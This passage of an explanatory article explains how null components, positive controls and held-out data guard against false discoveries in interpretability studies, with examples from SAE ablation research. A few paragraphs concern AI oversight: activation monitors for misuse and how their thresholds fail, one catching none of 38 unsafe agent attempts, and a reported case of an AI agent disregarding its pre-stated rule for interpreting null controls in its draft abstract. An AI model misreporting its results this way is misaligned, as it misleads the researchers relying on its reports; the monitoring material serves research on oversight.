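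A pipeline that rejects every null can still report false findings when features are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same activation, but only the second affects the output. A probe that reads the first will predict that raising that feature by 1 raises the output by 1, when the real effect is zero. If we add a little independent noise to each feature, the activations vary in every direction, but the predicted effect stays close to 1. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

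Interpretability researchers can measure these effects in the network instead of inferring them from ordinary text. Guo and colleagues estimated them from the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change to the activations. They then ablated single SAE features in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as arithmetic and recalling capital cities. Among ablations that changed the answer's probability, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change 91–97% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on probes.

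The probes did worse than a coin flip because they read only the final token of the prompt. If a feature was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, which counted as a wrong answer. A separate comparison better indicates how often a probe gets the direction wrong. For steering, Guo and colleagues compared the signs of the probe's and the gradient's estimates in cases where both differed significantly from zero. The signs were opposite in 27 of 141 cases for features chosen by an importance test, and in 22 of 80 for features chosen for their large probe weights.

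The importance test selected features separately for each task, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate to 5%. On new prompts, the estimated average effect of ablation was negligible for 208 of the 756 combinations of feature and task, or 28%. The 5% limit applies to whether a feature's activity helps to predict the output, so this result doesn't violate it, but a reader can't treat 5% as the error rate for a claim about ablation. Some of the 208 may still matter on individual prompts, since positive and negative effects can cancel out in an average.

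In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first in the importance test raised this to 35.3%, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, though it changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that favoured this kind of contrast, so it doesn't show how often a lower-ranked feature has the larger effect.

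The gradient can be inaccurate for large interventions, so these have to be tested directly. When they steered with five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most of the features that the importance test had selected.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides the field's errors into four kinds, and nulls are much better at detecting some than others.

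| Failure | What goes wrong | Can nulls detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result is due to chance, or would change with different data or random seeds | Partly. They reveal chance findings if they go through the same search, but not how much a real finding would vary |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network badly | Rarely. A poor explanation can still beat every null |
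| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Only if the method is flexible enough to fit the nulls too |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The study measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Only if the nulls have the measured property but lack the claimed one |

A circuit that restores 30% of a model's behaviour may easily beat random circuits that restore 5%, but it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. To reveal misspecification, *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting how much error remains after fitting the best explanation.

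The paper argues that nulls address much of the mismatch problem, and its sentiment probes on a randomised BERT are a good example. But the 16 nulls in the SAE experiment couldn't reveal a mismatch, because they had neither the enrichment the study measured nor the causal role it was meant to establish.

*Dead Salmons* considers non-identifiability, where rival explanations fit the same network, the deepest of the four problems. Sutter and colleagues exposed a case of it by using alignment maps flexible enough to fit an algorithm to any of their random networks. Usually, though, the rival explanations all fit the trained network and all outperform the nulls.

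### Two explanations that both fit perfectly

*Dead Salmons* illustrates this with a tiny network. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two components $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either $A$ or $B$ is 1. The output therefore always equals $X$. To test a circuit, we set every component outside it to zero. The last two columns of the table show the circuit's output when we also force one component to 1 while the input is 0. Forcing a component outside the circuit doesn't change the circuit's output.

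| | $X = 0$ | $X = 1$ | $X = 0$, $A$ forced to 1 | $X = 0$, $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with $B$ only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, the circuit with only $A$ and the circuit with only $B$ both match the network perfectly. They are rival explanations, because the information travels through $A$ in one and through $B$ in the other. The empty circuit, which serves as the null, fails whenever $X$ is 1. A study could therefore reject its null, find a circuit that matches the network perfectly on these inputs, and still describe only half of the mechanism.

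Preferring the smallest circuit makes this worse, because it rules out the correct circuit, which has both components. It also doesn't distinguish the other two circuits, because they are mirror images. Forcing each component to 1 solves the problem, since only the circuit with both components then matches the network in every column. But we knew in advance which interventions would distinguish the circuits. The paper notes that finding such interventions in a large network is an open problem.

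The example also suggests why ablation and activation disagreed about so many SAE features. If we ablate $A$ alone, $B$ still carries the input and the output doesn't change. The same happens if we ablate $B$ alone, so an ablation test would reject both components, although the network needs at least one of them. Activating either one while the input is 0 changes the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as evidence that a component is necessary and steering as evidence that it is sufficient, and in this example each component is sufficient but neither is necessary.

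Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found another case where ablation and steering give different results. Bal trained SAEs on a small artificial network that had to store more features than it had dimensions. The network sometimes stored two features as opposite directions along the same line. An SAE feature that activates for one of them is inactive for the other, so ablating it when only the other is present has no effect. But subtracting its direction steers the network towards that other feature. In five such pairs, Bal measured an ablation effect of exactly zero and a strong and specific steering effect.

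### What nulls need alongside them

A study needs positive controls in every setting it tests, since controls built the same way worked in Pythia-160M and failed in Pythia-410M. Ideally, the controls' effects should be about as large as those researchers hope to find, because larger effects would make the test look more sensitive than it is.

Tests on components with known effects can also reveal mistakes in the intervention itself. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of ablating single attention heads on a copying task. The corrected version removed each head's output before the projection that mixes the heads together, and the naive version did not. Their measured effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their five most important heads did not overlap. Testing both versions on a head with a known effect would probably have shown which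 one was wrong.

Held-out data guard against findings that are specific to the text used to choose the components. In the SAE experiment, 118 of the 600 selected features had the same concept, the "send" in "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the text used to choose the features, always in the same article, and never in the text used for ablation. If the study had used the same text for both steps, a single article could have determined the results for a fifth of its sample. Similarly, in the comparison of Pythia models, when the researchers scored mappings on the same text they had used to fit them, the prediction score accepted 80% of the nulls with eight examples and 20% with 8,192.

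The claim itself needs a test that doesn't reuse the evidence behind it, and researchers should choose that test before seeing its result. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, for example, ran an intervention test on a feature only if its association held among events matched on properties such as total charge.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also call for tests of alternative pathways when a claim is about how the unmodified model works. In the two-component network, activating $A$ shows that $A$ can control the output, but we also have to activate $B$ to find out whether $A$ is the only route.

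## Should null components be routine, and how should a study use them?

Null components should be routine in any study that searches many parts of a network and reports the ones that pass a test. They usually add little work, and without them a reader often can't tell whether 5% or 80% of the findings are likely to be false. They can't replace other checks, and they are easy to misuse.

### Why interpretability suits this method

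*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that interpretability researchers have full access to the system they study, so they can intervene anywhere and build whatever nulls they need. Neuroscientists can't rewire a brain at random and scan it again. Rotating the activations, shuffling the labels or re-initialising a block takes one forward pass (a single run of the model on the text) or less. An ablation null takes as much compute as a real candidate, so adding 1,000 nulls to a study of 5,000 features increases the compute by 20%. Randomised networks take more compute if each one needs its own SAE.

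The need for nulls is growing because AI agents can now produce claims faster than people can check them. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), experts spent an average of 2.2 hours checking each of 30 interpretability studies, 20 of them by AI agents. Over 90% of the studies had at least one reproducibility failure. Comparing an agent's explanations with human-written ones is quicker, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that apparent agreement can hide deeper problems.

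Agents can also keep searching for explanations without getting tired. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an agent that proposes a role for a component, tests it, and proposes another if the evidence refutes the first. Each new proposal gives another wrong idea a chance to pass, just as trying a steering vector at many settings does.

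In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of search by using language models to look for patterns in other models' outputs, such as a tendency to draw orange cats. The existing search methods they tried had false discovery rates between 40% and 95%. They studied behaviour rather than internal components, but an agent searching through SAE features has just as many chances to make a false discovery.

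Much interpretability work is exploratory and only generates hypotheses, but null components are useful there too. A researcher with time to follow up 20 features would like to know whether two or 17 of them are probably false. *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations, which is reasonable if the researchers call their results hypotheses and later test them on new data.

Others argue that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. *Dead Salmons* replies that many of the better methods, such as probes with limited capacity and comparisons with random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. We also need some measure of error to know whether a new method is better.

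A third view is that interpretability tools should be judged by their usefulness, but this also requires a baseline. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at cases where an interpretability tool had found the cause of a model's odd behaviour. It gave language models only a description of the behaviour and asked for the five most likely causes. For every model and behaviour, the cause the tool had found was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of samples. The tool may have been right each time, but researchers could often have guessed what it found. The paper adds that such tools may be more useful for other jobs, such as scanning large numbers of transcripts.

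### What researchers do now

Blinded null components do not yet seem to be standard practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, still lists cherry-picked examples and missing baselines, including random activations, among the field's persistent problems. The conference checklist reproduced in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) asks authors whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance, but authors can truthfully answer yes without having tested a null component. Studies don't always meet even that standard. The weaknesses Bai and colleagues found include poor statistical significance, unreliable effect sizes and conclusions based on too few results.

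Some interpretability agents include controls. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests each explanation on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that shouldn't. It also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when it searches for features. These are good precautions, but the control prompts only test whether a given feature responds to the right text, not how often the whole search would accept an irrelevant feature.

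In one step of the search, the agent clusters prompts by their activations and then tests which features differ between groups. If it uses those clusters as the groups, some features will differ even if the clusters are arbitrary, because the clusters were formed from the same activations. Benjamini–Hochberg can't correct p-values that are wrong for this reason, but running both steps on shuffled activations would reveal the problem.

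Some researchers now also use nulls to test AI agents that analyse data. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent 11 datasets, each with a yes/no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran it 100 times on each real dataset and 100 times on versions with every column shuffled, which destroyed any relationship between the columns. On five datasets, the agent clearly said yes to the real data and answered differently on the shuffled data. On another, it leaned towards yes, with an average of 55.8, but its answers overlapped too much with those it gave on the shuffled data. On the remaining five, its average answer was no, though a single run might still have said yes. The agent's stated confidence was a poor indicator of how stable its conclusions were.

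Two other designs could be adapted to interpretability. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 claims from each of several AI research agents, altered 25 of them to inflate the results, and checked whether AI auditors could find the altered ones. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's result depended on its experiments. Matched agents tried to reach the same result without the new measurements and failed in all 96 attempts.

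Running a null doesn't help if whoever runs it ignores the result. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a run in which an AI agent's planned null controls changed the results as much as the real data did. The agent had written down in advance how it would interpret the controls, but it ignored that rule in its draft abstract.

### False alarms in monitors

Testing on nulls is already normal for monitors that read a model's activations to detect misuse, because every false alarm causes problems. The nulls here are harmless conversations rather than components. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, for example, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set.

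A monitor's false alarm rate, like the rate measured with null components, differs from the false discovery rate. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, and a monitor flagged all the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a per-step false alarm rate can mislead. If steps are independent, a monitor that raises a false alarm on 5% of them will raise at least one in about 40% of harmless ten-step tasks. The rate therefore has to apply to whole tasks. Setting a threshold that we can be 95% confident keeps this rate below 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless tasks. With only 58, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would still have a probability of $0.95^{58}$, just over 5%, of raising no alarms.

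Gao then tested monitors on an AI agent exposed to malicious instructions. Two thresholds were set to give false alarms on 10% of tasks, but gave false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of new tasks. Another monitor ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt. An interpretability study could go wrong in the same ways if it measured its null components on different text from its candidates, or had no positive controls.

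### Alternatives to null components

Researchers have several other ways to look for false discoveries, and most of them detect different errors.

| Method | Cost | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null components | One extra test per null | How often irrelevant components pass the whole pipeline | Real effects that the study misinterprets |
| Permutation test | Rescoring after each shuffle, which is cheap with saved activations | Chance links between components and labels | Components that track something correlated with the concept |
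| Held-out replication | New text and a second test of each finding | Findings specific to the first text | Confounds that the new text shares |
| Randomised networks | A full run of the pipeline per network | Results that don't depend on training | Errors that arise only in trained networks |
| Networks with known circuits | Building the networks, which others can reuse | Both false and missed findings | Errors specific to real language models |

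When a permutation test gives exact p-values, it is usually a better choice than null components. Repantis and colleagues compared it with their decoy method on questions they had designed to be harder in known ways. With a 10% limit, both methods selected the same six patterns, but the decoys produced more false reports in the simulations described earlier. Null components are more useful when the pipeline includes a step that has no p-value, such as a language model's judgement of whether a feature makes sense.

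Held-out data complement nulls. In a separate analysis of one of the benchmarks, Repantis and colleagues found 20 patterns with a difference in error rate of at least ten percentage points. Only one had a larger difference than 95% of the decoys. On new questions, that pattern's difference shrank from 36 points to 5.

Testing patterns on new data leaves fewer queries for finding them. When Madras and colleagues spent half of each search method's queries on finding patterns and the other half on testing them, the false discovery rate fell to around the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. A new procedure, DISCO, recovered some of that loss by adapting to the number of patterns it had tested.

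Their approach also deals with overlapping features, which can undermine the guarantees for nulls. It replaces p-values with e-values, scores that average at most 1 when there is no effect. To report $k$ of $m$ candidates, the basic method requires each one's e-value to be at least

$$\frac{m}{\alpha k}$$

The guarantee then holds no matter how the tests depend on each other, but the evidence has to be stronger. To report 400 of 5,000 features at a 10% limit, each e-value must be at least 125. With the conversion formula that Madras and colleagues use, this requires a p-value of about 0.0004 or less, even at the most favourable setting, while Benjamini–Hochberg would accept 0.008. A p-value that small requires about 2,700 nulls.

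### The null has to search as widely as the study

A small, informal experiment from 2026 shows what can happen when the null gets fewer chances than the candidates. The goal was to extract facts, such as a person's native language, from the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B. A fact was accepted only if a separate database of linked facts independently supported it. All 55 accepted facts about native languages were correct.

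The experimenters then tried guessing "French" for everyone. This guess passed the database check 63 times and was right 88.9% of the time. Most of the apparent success came from how common French was among the people whose facts the check could support. A smaller result remained after they excluded very common answers. The method then extracted 696 facts, compared with 32 when it used the wrong person's activations and one when it used a random direction.

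Two more apparent successes disappeared. In one, 41 of an SAE's 24,576 features seemed to match known categories, but so did 23 random directions. After the experimenters made the test stricter, partly by requiring each feature to beat the best of 24,576 random directions, no features passed.

They also searched about 396,000 directions in the model's weights for ones that promoted particular programming idioms. All 13 idioms passed when compared with 500 random directions. But when the random search was as wide as the real one, the real directions did about as well as the random ones.

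We can calculate how unfair the first comparison was. If the real directions were no different from random ones, the best of 396,000 would still beat the best of 500 with probability

$$\frac{396{,}000}{396{,}000 + 500} \approx 99.9\%$$

so the study was almost certain to find something.

### A protocol

1. **State the claim.** Say what each reported component is supposed to do, on what text, and how large an effect counts.
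2. **Fix the pipeline and the threshold.** Use a pilot on separate text to choose them, and write down the rules for excluding components.
3. **Choose and match the nulls.** Match them on anything that could raise the score by itself, and decide in advance which kind will give the main estimate.
4. **Hide which components are nulls.** Give everything a neutral label in random order, and keep the key where neither the human nor the AI analyst can open it.
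5. **Search equally hard.** If the analyst can try five explanations or four ablation settings on a candidate, do the same for every null.
6. **Add positive controls.** Include some with effects about as small as the study hopes to detect.
7. **Report everything.** Give the number of candidates and nulls that entered, dropped out and passed, with a confidence interval for the false share and a reason for every exclusion.

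The nulls in step 3 only have to pass about as often as irrelevant candidates do. This answers the objection that no null is truly inert because almost any direction in a network has some effect. If a few nulls have the claimed effect, the estimate of false discoveries will be too high, which is safer than too low. Setting a minimum effect size in step 1 also keeps trivial effects from counting as findings.

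Stopping authors from choosing easy nulls is harder. It helps to fix the choice in advance and to report results for each kind of null separately. A reviewer or another team could also supply a second set of nulls, mixed in unlabeled with the real components, as entrapment sequences are in proteomics. Authors should publish the null scores as well as the pass rate, so that readers can see whether the nulls came close to the threshold.

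Hiding the labels may not be enough if nulls look different. An AI analyst might notice that scrambled features have unusually few correlations with other features and judge them more harshly. Researchers can check for this by training a classifier to distinguish nulls from low-scoring candidates. If the classifier can easily tell them apart, the analyst probably can too.

Finally, a low pass rate can give false assurance, as the ablation results in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* showed. A study can avoid this by reporting the pass rate as evidence only for the claim that its pipeline tested, and by testing any stronger claim separately.

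### An invented study of 5,000 features

Suppose researchers want to know which of 5,000 SAE features affect how a model rates film reviews. They claim that ablating each reported feature changes the ratings of new reviews by more than a minimum amount. For each feature, they try four ablation settings on 200 reviews and keep the largest average change. The feature passes if that change exceeds a threshold from their pilot study.

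They add 1,000 nulls, which are random directions drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. They match each null to a randomly chosen feature on how often it fires and how much ablating it changes the activations. By the earlier formula, 1,000 nulls are about enough for a 10% limit if at least 50 features have detectable effects, since 5,000/(0.1 × 50) = 1,000. They also include 100 positive controls, half with the smallest effect they care about and half with twice that effect.

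Testing the features takes 5,000 × 4 × 200 = 4 million forward passes. The nulls take another 800,000 and the positive controls 80,000. An AI agent runs the tests on the 6,100 components with neutral labels. The plan excludes any component that fires in fewer than 30 of the reviews.

| | Features | Nulls | Positive controls, small effect | Positive controls, double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered | 5,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
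| Excluded | 200 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Tested | 4,800 | 960 | 50 | 50 |
| Passed | 400 | 12 | 30 | 47 |

The null acceptance rate is 12/960, or 1.25%. If every feature were irrelevant, we'd expect 1.25% of 4,800, or 60, to pass. The estimated false share is therefore 60/400, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval for the null acceptance rate is about 0.65% to 2.17%, which puts the false share between 8% and 26%.

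The result depends on following the protocol. If the researchers had tried the nulls only at the first ablation setting, and three had passed, they would have expected 15 false passes and reported a false share of 4%. If they had opened the key and then discarded six of the 12 passing nulls for seeming related to sentiment, the estimate would have fallen to about 7.5%. They might have been right about those six, but readers could judge this only if the study reported both figures.

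If the researchers had promised to keep the false discovery rate below 10%, they couldn't report all 400 features, because the estimate with the "+1" is 16%. They would have to tighten the threshold by the rule described earlier. If 250 features and three nulls passed the stricter threshold, the estimate would be (4/961) × 4,800/250, or 8%, and they could report those 250 features.

In the positive controls, the test detected 60% of the small effects and 94% of the larger ones. About 340 of the 400 findings are probably true, so if most real effects are between those two sizes, there are roughly 360 to 570 real features. The study would then have missed between 20 and 230 of them, so a feature's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it doesn't affect the ratings. A reader who picks 20 of the 400 reported features at random for further work should expect about three to be false.
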